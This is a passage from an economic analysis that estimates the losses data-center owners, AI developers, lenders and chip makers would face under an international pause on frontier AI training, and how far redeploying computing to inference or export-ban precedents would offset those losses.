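| Alphabet | $924 billion | $131 billion | $1,055 billion |
| Meta | $455 billion | $356 billion | $810 billion |
| Amazon | $254 billion | $165 billion | $419 billion |
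| Microsoft and Oracle | about $270 billion | about $650 billion | about $900 billion |

The companies report purchase commitments differently. Where a price or quantity can change, Alphabet's note on its long-term contracts uses the contract maximum, while Meta and Amazon use the minimum. Alphabet's total includes ordinary open purchase orders, while Amazon excludes orders it can generally cancel. Microsoft's latest quarterly filing gives no total for purchases, so any count must use an older report. If a fund paid a fixed share of disclosed commitments, Alphabet would receive far more than Amazon, partly because of how it reports them.

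Some of the committed money has little to do with training. Alphabet's and Amazon's commitments include licenses for films and other content, and Meta's include parts for consumer devices. Much of Meta's total is for computing power it will rent from cloud companies. Those companies have to buy accelerators to supply it, so the same project can appear in both Meta's commitments and the cloud company's.

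The Wall Street Journal also found about $3 trillion in August, but for nine companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026). That total can include both a hyperscaler's order for accelerators and Nvidia's order for the memory inside them. In July the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the off-balance-sheet liabilities of five US technology companies at $1.65 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *AI investment pushes hidden liabilities at US tech giants*. Because the totals depend so much on which companies and contracts are counted, a treaty should list the contracts it covers rather than refer to "commitments" in general.

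A short pause would affect only a fraction of the total, because the payments stretch over many years. Some of Alphabet's energy contracts run until 2054. Alphabet owes $213 billion of its purchase commitments within twelve months. Meta owes $167 billion by the end of 2027, and Amazon owes $78 billion by then for property and equipment. These payments total about $460 billion, or 30 percent of the three companies' commitments in these categories.

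Even payments that fall within a pause are not losses in themselves. If Amazon cancels a server order, it loses only the cancellation fee, which reduces the server maker's claim by the same amount.

Energy contracts are harder to leave. Alphabet's generally have "take-or-pay" terms, which require it to pay for a minimum amount of energy whether or not it uses it, and carry substantial termination fees. Suppose a contract requires $100 million a year for ten more years and the fee for leaving is $400 million. If the owner has no use for the power, its loss is at most $400 million. The loss could be smaller if the owner can resell the electricity, which seems likely where power is scarce. Under one of Meta's cloud contracts, Meta could owe up to $14.7 billion over five years, but it owes less if the provider sells the capacity to other customers. A compensation fund could use a similar clause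 to reduce its payments when owners resell their power.

### What one campus could lose

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI training campus costs $8.2 billion. Computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion, the building for $2.2 billion and the additional power supply for $0.4 billion. The computing equipment includes about 1,170 racks of Nvidia accelerators at around $4 million each, or $4.7 billion in total. Networking, storage and other equipment make up the rest of the $5.6 billion.

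A data center's building and power connection last much longer than its computers. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers seven to 40 years. Some accelerators may lose their commercial value sooner, because newer chips can do the same work with less electricity. Gartner expects most companies that rent out AI computing will not recover their investments before the current generation of chips is replaced.

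Companies usually spread the cost of equipment evenly over its useful life. By that method, the $5.6 billion loses $1.87 billion of value a year if the useful life is three years and $0.93 billion a year if it is six.

| Age of equipment when the pause begins | Remaining value, three-year life | Remaining value, six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| New | $5.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 1 year | $3.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
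| 2 years | $1.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 3 years | $0 | $2.8 billion |
| 5 years | $0 | $0.9 billion |

How much of this value the pause would strand depends on what the owner may still do with the machines. Take a campus that is two years old, and assume that its building and power supply last 20 years. In a mild case, the owner moves the equipment to inference, where it keeps three quarters of its value, and the building loses nothing. In a severe case, inspectors order the owner to shut down the equipment permanently and forbid its sale, while the building keeps half its value for some other tenant. (The shares are only illustrations.)

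| Two-year-old campus | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining value of equipment | $1.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Remaining value of building and power supply | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Loss in the mild case | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Loss in the severe case | $3.0 billion | $4.9 billion |

The treaty's design affects the claim more than the lifetime of the chips does, but the lifetime still changes the claim by $1.9 billion in the severe case. Owners would argue for a six-year lifetime. A fund should check what similar machines were earning at that age before the pause, because the depreciation schedule a company chooses can turn out to be too slow.

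The building might lose value even in the mild case. In an earlier draft of the same study, Van Nieuwerburgh notes that training campuses can be far from users, since a split-second delay hardly matters in training. Many inference services need to respond quickly, so they work better near cities. A remote campus would still suit slower jobs, such as processing documents overnight, but its owner might have to charge less. The power connection should hold its value best, because new ones can take years to obtain.

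For the industry as a whole, the choice of lifetime matters less than it does for a two-year-old campus, because most of the equipment is newer than that. Van Nieuwerburgh's five companies will have spent about $1.2 trillion over 2025 and 2026. If two thirds of that went on computing equipment, the equipment cost $800 billion. If they bought it evenly through each year, its remaining value at the end of 2026 would be about $580 billion with a three-year life and $690 billion with a six-year life. Both figures somewhat overstate the value of AI equipment bought in those years, since they include ordinary servers and treat some of Amazon's warehouse spending as computing, but they leave out everything bought before 2025. The gap between the two figures would widen if the pause began after spending had leveled off and the equipment had aged.

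A pause could also change how long accelerators stay useful. The main argument for a three-year life is that better chips will make the old ones uncompetitive. Under a production stop, no better chips would arrive, and owners could run the old ones until they wore out. An accelerator that would otherwise have been nearly worthless in 2029 might then still earn substantial income, and some owners would gain compared with the baseline.

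Resale offers chip owners limited protection against losses. Van Nieuwerburgh compares loans secured on AI chips with aircraft leasing, where lenders can usually find another airline to take the plane, and considers chips riskier collateral because they become obsolete sooner. Prices from before a pause would be a poor guide to prices afterward. Under a training-only pause, many owners might try to sell accelerators at once, and the only buyers would be companies that wanted them for inference. Some of those buyers would otherwise have bought new chips, so part of what the owners recovered would be lost sales for Nvidia. Under a production stop, used chips could sell for more, if the treaty allowed them to be traded.

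### Leases, joint ventures and private credit

Companies increasingly use data centers they do not own. Hyperscalers used to pay for construction out of their earnings, but their capex has grown too large for that. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter equaled 121 percent of the cash its business brought in, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, expects the industry to rely more on debt, with a fast-growing role for private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) (*Financing the AI boom*, 2026).

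Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the best-documented case. In 2025 Meta sold 80 percent of the project to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. The resulting joint venture borrowed $27 billion from bondholders toward a total cost of around $30 billion. Meta will be the only tenant from 2029. It can end the lease every four years, but if it does, the owners put the property up for sale and Meta has to pay the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum.

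Suppose the finished campus is worth $30 billion and a pause cuts that to $18 billion. The joint venture's owners lose their $3 billion of equity first. Meta bears the remaining $9 billion if it leaves and its guarantee covers all the debt, but the bondholders bear it if Meta cannot pay. Meta could first leave in 2033. If it stays, it bears the loss by paying rent for a building worth less than it expected. The total loss is $12 billion in each case, although it may take years to appear in anyone's accounts.

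Meta has disclosed an initial lease commitment of about $12.3 billion for Hyperion, according to 金融界, and has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely. A fund that looked only at Meta's disclosures could miss much of the exposure. If it instead added the lease commitment to the $30 billion campus and the $27 billion of bonds, it would get $69 billion, more than twice what the property cost. The safest method is to count the campus once, by comparing its value before and after the pause, and to divide the loss according to the existing contracts.

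Hyperion's structure is likely to spread. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that outside investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion hyperscalers need to expand between 2025 and 2028, including about $800 billion from private credit. The outside money goes mainly into buildings and power supply, where debt often covers 70 to 80 percent of the cost. Hyperscalers mostly buy the computing equipment themselves, so their shareholders would bear most of the loss on accelerators. Lenders would be more exposed if a pause left buildings empty.

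The smaller AI clouds, often called neoclouds, are in a weaker position because they have no advertising or shopping business to cover their debts. A fall in rents could quickly cause losses for their lenders, who may be in countries that make no chips and host few data centers. If a treaty paid only the states where the equipment stood, lenders elsewhere would depend on the borrower to pass the money on.

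### Losses that would happen without a pause

Some of this investment may lose its value even if training continues. In October, Gartner (2026) estimated that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure was at risk of impairment by the end of 2030, assuming companies did not slow down. An impairment is a write-down a company makes when it no longer expects an asset to earn back its book value.

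Gartner estimates that data-center owners would have to take in $8.5 trillion through 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. It forecasts that they will receive no more than $3.6 trillion, because much of what customers pay for AI goes to companies that own little infrastructure. That leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*).

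The gap is larger than any likely loss, because an owner that earned 5 percent instead of 12 would add to the gap without losing money. The $3.5 trillion is also an amount at risk, and companies would probably cut their spending if revenue disappointed. Demand also appears strong. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 48 percent in the third quarter, and its finance chief says that demand still exceeds supply. Gartner's figure is therefore better used as an upper estimate of baseline losses than as a forecast.

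Even so, it could remove most of a claim. Gartner expects total spending of $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, so the $3.5 trillion is about 47 percent of it. Suppose data centers that cost $100 are worth only $40 after a pause. If $47 of the $60 loss would have happened anyway, the pause caused only $13 of it. If only a third of that $47, or about $16, would have been lost anyway, the pause caused $44. Compensating owners for the full $60 would insure them against bad investments at no charge.

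Most of the assets at risk do not exist yet, because about $6 trillion of the spending in Gartner's forecast falls between 2027 and 2030. A fund therefore should not simply subtract $3.5 trillion from the claims. If the same 47 percent applied to the $1.5 trillion spent by the end of 2026, the deduction for existing assets would be about $700 billion.

A pause might save the owners money on the later spending. A company that is about to spend $100 on a data center worth $53 would lose $47. If a pause let it cancel for a fee of $20, it would be $27 better off. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) makes a similar case about local opposition to data centers. It argues that each developer spends heavily on training mainly because its rivals do, and that a shortage of new data centers would let all of them spend less. Owners would dispute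 that a pause would save them money, and could point out that they chose to invest. But to get compensation for a cancelled project, a company would have to show that the project was likely to make a profit.

Neoclouds would find that hardest. Gartner predicts that more than 80 percent of them will stop operating independently by 2030, and shares in CoreWeave, one of the largest, fell 17 percent in October even though there was no pause. If a neocloud failed a year into a pause, a fund would have to judge whether the company would have survived without the pause. The company's share and bond prices from before governments began to discuss a pause would be better evidence than its own business plan.

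Local politics would also have stopped some projects. In November 2026, US voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate suggesting that about half of proposed US additions are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny. An owner whose site had no permit or power connection when the pause began could claim little more than what it had already spent on land and plans.

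## Measurements of computing use: how far inference offsets the losses

In a training-only pause, data-center owners could recover some of the rent they lose from research by selling that computing for inference. How much they recover depends on how much computing research uses now and what customers would pay for more inference. The evidence on research use is improving, but there is still very little on what customers would pay.

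### How developers divide their computing

The best figures come from the accounts in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its planned stock-market listing. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, writes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that these accounts put a limit on the research share. Paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Because this remainder includes inference for free users, the research share is smaller than the remainder, though it is unclear by how much.

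Anthropic may not know the exact split either. The filing, as quoted by Gan, describes the company's computing as "a single, fungible pool", which the company assesses as a whole rather than by workload. Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety relied on best-effort labels from a single week. A claims body therefore could not rely on asking the company for last year's training hours.

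Only outside estimates are available for OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI estimated that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 and about half in 2025.

| Developer and period | Share of computing costs | What the share covers | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62% | Everything except paying customers | Company accounts |
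| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73% | Everything except paying customers | Company accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | Research and development | Epoch AI estimate |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | Research and development | Epoch AI estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | Research and development | Epoch AI estimate |

Gan's own model gives 50 percent of computing to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. This split is a scenario assumption rather than a measurement. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), labels the 50 percent research share as "imposed". The examples below also use 50 percent, because it keeps the arithmetic simple and lies within the range of the estimates.

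The split of computing between training and inference changes quickly. Anthropic's spending on everything except serving paying customers grew faster than its spending on serving them, even as its sales grew rapidly. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, discusses a further shift from inference to training as AI takes over more of AI research. A later pause might therefore free a larger share of computing.

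The research rent at stake is large but much smaller than the chip makers' sales. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or $39 billion at an annual rate, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile that draws on the filing. If OpenAI still spends half on research and Anthropic still spends 73 percent on everything except paying customers, the two together pay about $54 billion a year for computing that a pause might free. Anthropic's computing costs have been rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI data note by You.

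### The share of the world's computing

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. Other chips run openly available models, video generators, and systems that choose social media posts and advertisements.

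Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share from the 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity that OpenAI had disclosed. It converted this into a number of chips and checked the result against press reports that OpenAI had spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The figures for Google and Meta are closer to guesses, because both companies use the same chips for many other purposes.

If the five developers used 45 percent of the world's AI computing and put 55 percent of that into research, stopping all their research would free about a quarter of the world's total. That share has probably risen since, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the world. But a treaty that banned only large training runs would free less, because developers could continue small experiments. A quarter is a reasonable working figure for the world, though a single developer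 may free half or more of its own computing.

### What customers would pay for the extra supply

Owners could use the freed machines immediately, but they might have to cut prices to find customers. Price elasticity measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. At an elasticity of 2, a price cut of 1 percent raises sales by about 2 percent.

Call the research share r and the elasticity e. Moving all the research machines to inference multiplies the supply of inference by 1/(1 − r), so supply doubles if r is 0.5. If the elasticity is the same at every price, selling that supply means multiplying the price by (1 − r)^(1/e). Revenue is quantity times price, which gives:

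**Inference revenue is multiplied by (1/(1 − r))^(1 − 1/e)**

The table shows the results for r = 0.5. The last column assumes that a machine earned the same rent from research as from inference, and that inference rents rise and fall with inference revenue.

| Elasticity | New price, as share of old | Inference revenue multiplied by | Lost research rent replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 1.41 | 41% |
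| 1.1 | 53% | 1.07 | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.50 | −50% |

An owner that received $50 from research and $50 from inference before the pause would receive $71 in total at an elasticity of 2, replacing $21 of the lost $50. At an elasticity of 0.5 it would receive only $25, because the extra inference would also cut the rent on the machines that already served customers. Owners as a group would then earn more by leaving the freed machines idle, but many competing owners are unlikely to do this, since each would gain by switching its own machines on.

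Rents may hold up better than the table suggests, because developers charge customers far more than they spend on the computing to serve them. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, while the computing for its paying customers cost at most $2.4 billion. In the third quarter its revenue was 1.72 times its entire computing bill, including research. If it moved every machine to paying customers and its revenue did not grow, it could still afford the rent on all of them.

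Whether Anthropic would keep paying depends on its contracts. Sacra reports that it has $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, of which $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months from the end of September. The total covers far more than the $180 billion of cloud contracts mentioned earlier, and the amount due in those twelve months slightly exceeds Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Its customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, and most can leave at any time. Kahn (2026) stresses this mismatch in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A fall in inference revenue would therefore hit Anthropic first. It would reach the data-center owners when the contracts expired, or sooner if Anthropic could not pay.

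### Evidence on the elasticity

The most direct evidence is an estimate by Demirer and colleagues (2025), which Gan cites. It puts the short-run elasticity of demand for tokens, the pieces of text that developers charge for, just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, inference would replace only 7 percent of the lost research rent.

The long-run elasticity may be higher, because businesses need time to build products around cheaper AI. But a single provider that cuts its price also takes customers from its rivals, while a pause would push down all providers' prices. If the estimate includes customers switching between models, the elasticity for the whole market is lower. In Gan's model, the value of customer services grows with the square root of their quantity, which corresponds to an elasticity of 2 and is considerably more optimistic than the estimate.

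Market trends also point roughly to a price elasticity near one. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years ago, while prices have fallen almost as fast. Better models and new users account for part of that growth, which suggests that the elasticity for price alone is below one. However, the steepest price falls are for a fixed level of ability, and many customers have moved to newer, more expensive models. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, costs five times as much per token as its Sonnet 5.5. The average price customers pay has therefore fallen less than headline prices, so their response to price may be stronger than it looks.

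Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though the company estimates that price cuts lowered it by about $600 million. We can't calculate the elasticity from these figures because it is unclear how much of the extra use came from the lower prices, but other causes of growth clearly mattered more.

An elasticity of about one is the safest assumption for the first months of a pause. The machines freed from training would then add almost nothing to total inference revenue until demand grew, unless customers already wanted more inference than they could get.

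### Demand growth and the chip makers' loss

Growth in demand for inference could absorb the freed computing fairly quickly. If the pause frees half of all computing and demand doubles every year at constant prices, inference will use the freed half after twelve months. If the pause frees a share r and demand grows by a factor g each year, this takes ln(1/(1 − r))/ln(g) years. Both calculations assume that owners add no new machines in the meantime.

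| Yearly growth in demand | Time to absorb a freed half | Time to absorb a freed quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 months | 1.5 months |
| 4.6 times | 5 months | 2 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 5 months |
| 1.3 times | 32 months | 13 months |

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Token volumes at Google and across all providers have been growing about that fast, while global inference capacity grows 3.4 times a year. Tenfold growth is too high for this purpose because prices fell over the same period. Revenue is a better guide, since it does not change with prices when elasticity is one. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, or 4.6 times at an annual rate, although some of that may have come at its competitors' expense. Doubling is therefore a cautious assumption by recent standards.

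The condition that owners add no new machines matters a great deal because the world's stock of AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If demand only doubled and every planned machine still arrived, the surplus would grow. Owners would cancel orders long before that happened, which would shift the loss to the chip makers.

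In a simplified example, an owner has 100 accelerators, the pause frees 50 of them, and the owner's customers will need 50 more over the coming year. A new accelerator costs $10, of which the chip maker keeps $7.50, roughly Nvidia's margin. The old accelerators work as well as new ones.

| What happens | Owner's loss | Chip maker's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freed machines stand idle and the owner buys 50 new ones | $500 | $0 | $500 |
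| Freed machines serve the new demand and the owner buys none | $0 | $375 | $375 |
| Freed machines serve customers previously turned away, and the owner still buys 50 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Reusing the machines offsets the owner's whole loss, but it saves the world economy only $125, the cost of making replacements. The chip maker loses the other $375. A fund that credited the full $500 of inference earnings against the owner's claim and ignored the chip maker's loss would greatly overstate the offset. Inference cancels the whole loss only in the last case, where customers had been waiting for capacity. In all three cases, the chip maker may also lose sales of accelerators that research teams would have bought during the year.

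This one-time displacement would be modest for the world as a whole. At the recent growth rate, the stock of computing power grows by 25% in a little over two months. The pace may be slowing, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that lower rate, 25% growth in the stock would take about three months. Losing two to three months of data-center sales would cost Nvidia about $55 billion to $80 billion in gross profit at its current rate. Because suppliers are sold out, other buyers might take some of those chips.

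### Whether demand depends on new models

These absorption times assume that customers would want much more of the same models. Part of the recent growth came from models that could do new kinds of work, especially programming and long autonomous tasks. Epoch AI says that future demand depends heavily on how capabilities develop, which is hard to forecast. If growth fell to 30 percent a year without new models, absorbing a freed half of computing capacity would take more than two and a half years.

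The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Developers keep their revenue up by releasing better models, for which they can charge more. A long pause would also prevent this, and competition would gradually erode the wide margins that now protect the owners' rents.

However, existing models still have many potential users. Only about half of developers used AI daily in mid-2025, so use could grow without any improvement in the models. Epoch AI calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much of it as engineers at Meta or Apple do, they alone would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. Nvidia's newest chips installed by the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second, depending on the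 length of the requests.

A global pause would also remove developers' risk of losing customers when a competitor releases a more capable model. Sacra notes that business customers move work between Anthropic and OpenAI as each release changes which model is best. Growth would probably slow during a pause, but it is unlikely to stop in the first year, while companies are still learning to use the models they have.

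### Machines built for training

Some training machines may be poorly suited to serving customers. Anthropic warns in its filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that does not suit them. Gan treats this as an extreme case called "no redeployment", in which the freed computing serves no additional customers, so the offset is zero whatever the elasticity.

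Memory is one likely problem. Epoch AI's analysis shows that the two stages of answering a request strain different parts of the machine. Reading the request mostly takes arithmetic, while writing the answer, one token at a time, mostly depends on how fast data moves from memory to the processor. A cluster with fast processors but slow memory would write fewer answers than its processing power suggests. Long requests make this worse. The same chips can produce 20 billion tokens per second when each request is 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million when it is 128,000.

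A recent deal suggests that the owners of most large clusters will still find tenants. In 2026 xAI, which had built Colossus to train its own models, agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to a competitor, Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which thinks the price may include a large premium. The deal is weaker evidence about demand during a pause, because Anthropic can also use the machines for research and would not pay for that use once research had stopped.

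### Whether better software would leave chips idle

Providers keep getting more inference out of each chip. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for long, multi-step AI tasks grew 4.6 times in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. AI Futures Project expects engineers to keep improving inference during a pause. If customers needed only a fixed number of tokens, these gains would leave a growing share of the freed machines idle.

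But these gains also make tokens cheaper, so customers buy more. If each chip does 1.8 times as much work at the same rent, the number of chips that customers need changes by a factor of 1.8^(e − 1), where e is the price elasticity of demand for tokens. At an elasticity of 1, the extra use exactly cancels the saving, and if demand doubles yearly, inference takes twelve months to absorb a freed half of the chips. It takes less than seven months at an elasticity of 2 and about twenty at 0.5. Better software therefore hurts chip owners only if the elasticity is below 1.

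The 1.8 figure is probably too high as an estimate of the effect on freed machines, because some of the gain came from new chips with better memory, which would not help owners of older chips.

### What inspectors would allow

Inspectors may restrict some inference, because a developer could have its models generate text during the pause and store it for later training. To prevent this, AI Futures Project suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders and not to train on customers' data or on records of their own service. These rules would cost data-center owners little. They mainly affect contractors that use inference to produce training data, and many of those would lose their business in a pause anyway.

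Auditing errors could cost more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer log the accelerator-hours behind every workload and publish the totals. In its hypothetical example, research on capabilities falls from 66 percent of computing to 20 percent, and customers receive 51 percent. Dean and Larsen consider simple logging too easy to cheat, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If a treaty required developers to leave that much computing idle as a safety margin, OpenAI and Anthropic would pay about $5 billion a year for the unused machines.

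Losses would be much larger in an unprepared international pause, because countries might have to switch off most of their accelerators, leaving none free to provide extra inference.

Owners as a group might still lose less than one would expect from the number of idle machines. If 50 of 100 accelerators had served customers and inspectors let only 40 run, supply would fall by a fifth. With a demand elasticity of one, the price would rise by a quarter and total inference revenue would stay the same. Customers would get less computing at a higher price. The owners of the approved machines would gain, while the others would earn nothing and could claim their full loss. A treaty could reduce such claims by approving the same fraction of each owner's machines.

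### Signs of unmet demand

The offset works best if customers are already waiting for capacity, since owners can then rent out freed machines without cutting prices. There is good evidence of such a shortage in 2026. Anthropic says in its filing that demand has historically exceeded its available computing. In the third quarter its profit margin fell mainly because it spent $5 billion, about half of its computing costs, on short-term computing at higher prices. The hourly price of renting an accelerator had risen by about 30 percent by May, although chips normally lose value as they age. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that software developers have complained of usage limits and blocked tools.

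Some of this demand may be easy to cut. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* describes technology workers competing to use the most tokens, a habit that employers could easily stop. Epoch AI found that the newest chips alone could have handled all the world's token traffic if most requests were short or of medium length. The shortage is therefore clearest for long tasks, which use far more computing per answer.

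Research also contributes to the shortage. Gan infers that Anthropic sells less inference than its customers would buy so that it can keep machines for research. A pause would let Anthropic serve those customers and would remove the research demand that has helped bid up rents. At an elasticity of one, freeing a quarter of the world's computing would cut rents by a quarter, roughly undoing the 30 percent rise.

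How much the owners recover therefore depends on how much demand for inference is unmet. If the pause freed a quarter of the world's computing, owners could rent out all of it at current prices only if customers already wanted a third more inference than they can get. If customers wanted a sixth more, and the price elasticity of demand was one, inference would replace half of the lost research rent. In late 2026, unmet demand of a sixth seems likely and a third seems possible, but no one has measured it. Owners would recover much less if the pause began after new data centers had ended the shortage.

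## Past interruptions: export bans, a model withdrawal and a market fall

No government has stopped frontier training, but governments have stopped particular sales of chips, machines and models. These cases show what losses companies recorded and how much they later recovered. A one-day fall in technology shares in November 2026 produced a far larger loss figure, which claimants might be tempted to use.

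| Case | What stopped | How long | Loss | Recovered later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20 chip | Sales to China | Four months by law, much longer in practice | $4.5 billion charge, plus $10.5 billion of sales by July 2025 | About $0.7 billion |
| ASML's advanced machines | Sales to China | EUV since 2019, some older types since 2024 | €0.7–1.1 billion a year, excluding EUV | More than all of it, from permitted machines |
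| Two Anthropic models | All customer access | 19 days | At most about $2.4 billion of sales | Unknown |
| Technology shares | No sales | One day of trading | About $3 trillion of market value | Not comparable |

### The H20 ban

Nvidia designed the H20 chip mainly for Chinese customers, to comply with earlier US export rules. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion (NVIDIA, 2025). It expected to lose about $8.0 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it could no longer use and supplies it had committed to buy.

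Adding the $10.5 billion of lost sales to the $4.5 billion charge gives $15.0 billion, but this counts some production costs twice. Nvidia's gross margin that quarter was 71.3 percent excluding the charge, so the lost margin on those sales was about $7.5 billion.

| Item | Sum of Nvidia's figures | Loss identity |
|---|---|---|
| Orders it could not ship by April 27 | $2.5 billion | $1.8 billion |
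| Expected lost sales, May to July | $8.0 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Unsold stock and purchase commitments | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Sales to a buyer outside China | not counted | −$0.65 billion |
| Later sales to China under license | not counted | −$0.06 billion |
| **Total** | **$15.0 billion** | **$11.3 billion** |

Nvidia's company-wide margin seems to be a fair guide to its margin on the H20. In the quarter after the ban, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge, according to StorageNewsletter's *Nvidia* (2025), a copy of the company's results. If Nvidia had written all of those chips down to zero, they cost about 28 percent of their selling price, leaving a margin of about 72 percent.

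Those redirected sales replaced only 6 percent of the $10.5 billion. Buyers elsewhere could get better chips than the H20, so they had little reason to buy it. Nvidia could redirect its suppliers' capacity more easily than its finished stock, because newer accelerators also need memory and packaging. It is unclear how much capacity the ban freed.

Nvidia's total sales grew by 65 percent that fiscal year, to $215.9 billion, but most of that growth would probably have happened without the ban. A fund should deduct only the sales that the ban made possible. Another estimate of the loss comes from Nvidia's executive pay rules, which automatically lowered the top revenue goal for the year from $190 billion to $160 billion after the H20 controls, according to The Energy Mag. That $30 billion cut is close to the $26.5 billion obtained by adding the $2.5 billion of unshipped orders to three quarters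 at $8.0 billion each. But Nvidia's actual sales beat the original goal by $26 billion, so a fund that compared total sales with that goal would have found no loss.

### China sales after the ban

The United States granted some H20 licenses in August 2025, but sales hardly resumed. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia estimated at the time that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China in one quarter if political issues were resolved. By its next annual report, Nvidia had sold about $60 million under those licenses, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Quartz noted that Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from using the chip because of security concerns.

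The cause of the loss therefore changed over time. Until August 2025, the US license rule was enough to explain it. After that, a claimant against the United States would have had to show that Chinese customers would have bought the chips if it had never intervened. The estimate of $2 billion to $5 billion also makes it harder to use $8.0 billion a quarter as the baseline indefinitely.

In February 2026 the United States began to license small amounts of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that the Chinese government had restricted purchases, and that it had taken a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and supply commitments. It then shipped a fraction of what its licenses allowed, worth less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion of data-center sales that quarter. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that in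 the next quarter Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and the H200, before it stopped shipping them. That was a third of the $7.1 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold or had ready to sell in the quarter of the ban.

The resumed sales were also less profitable. The H200s had to go through the United States for inspection and incurred a 25 percent tariff there, which Nvidia could not pass on to its customers. If a chip sells for $100, costs $25 to make, and has a customs value equal to its price, the tariff cuts Nvidia's profit on it from $75 to $50. If a treaty put fees or inspection costs on sales after a pause, a fund should deduct the reduced margin on those sales rather than the old one.

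By 2026 Nvidia was growing quickly without China. In August it forecast sales of $108 billion for the next quarter, up 12 percent from the quarter before, assuming no data-center computing revenue from China. Its founder said that growth without supply limits "would be a lot higher," according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). When a company can sell everything its suppliers can make, losing one country's market costs it little beyond the stock made for that country.

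A worldwide production stop would leave Nvidia no unrestricted country to sell to. The H20 charge equaled 64 percent of the quarter's $7.1 billion of H20 business, and the same share of Nvidia's latest quarterly data-center sales would be about $69 billion. That figure could be far too low, because Nvidia held $31.6 billion of inventory in July 2026 and has since raised its commitments to suppliers to $390 billion. A training-only pause would also apply in every country, but it would be much milder because Nvidia could still sell chips for inference.

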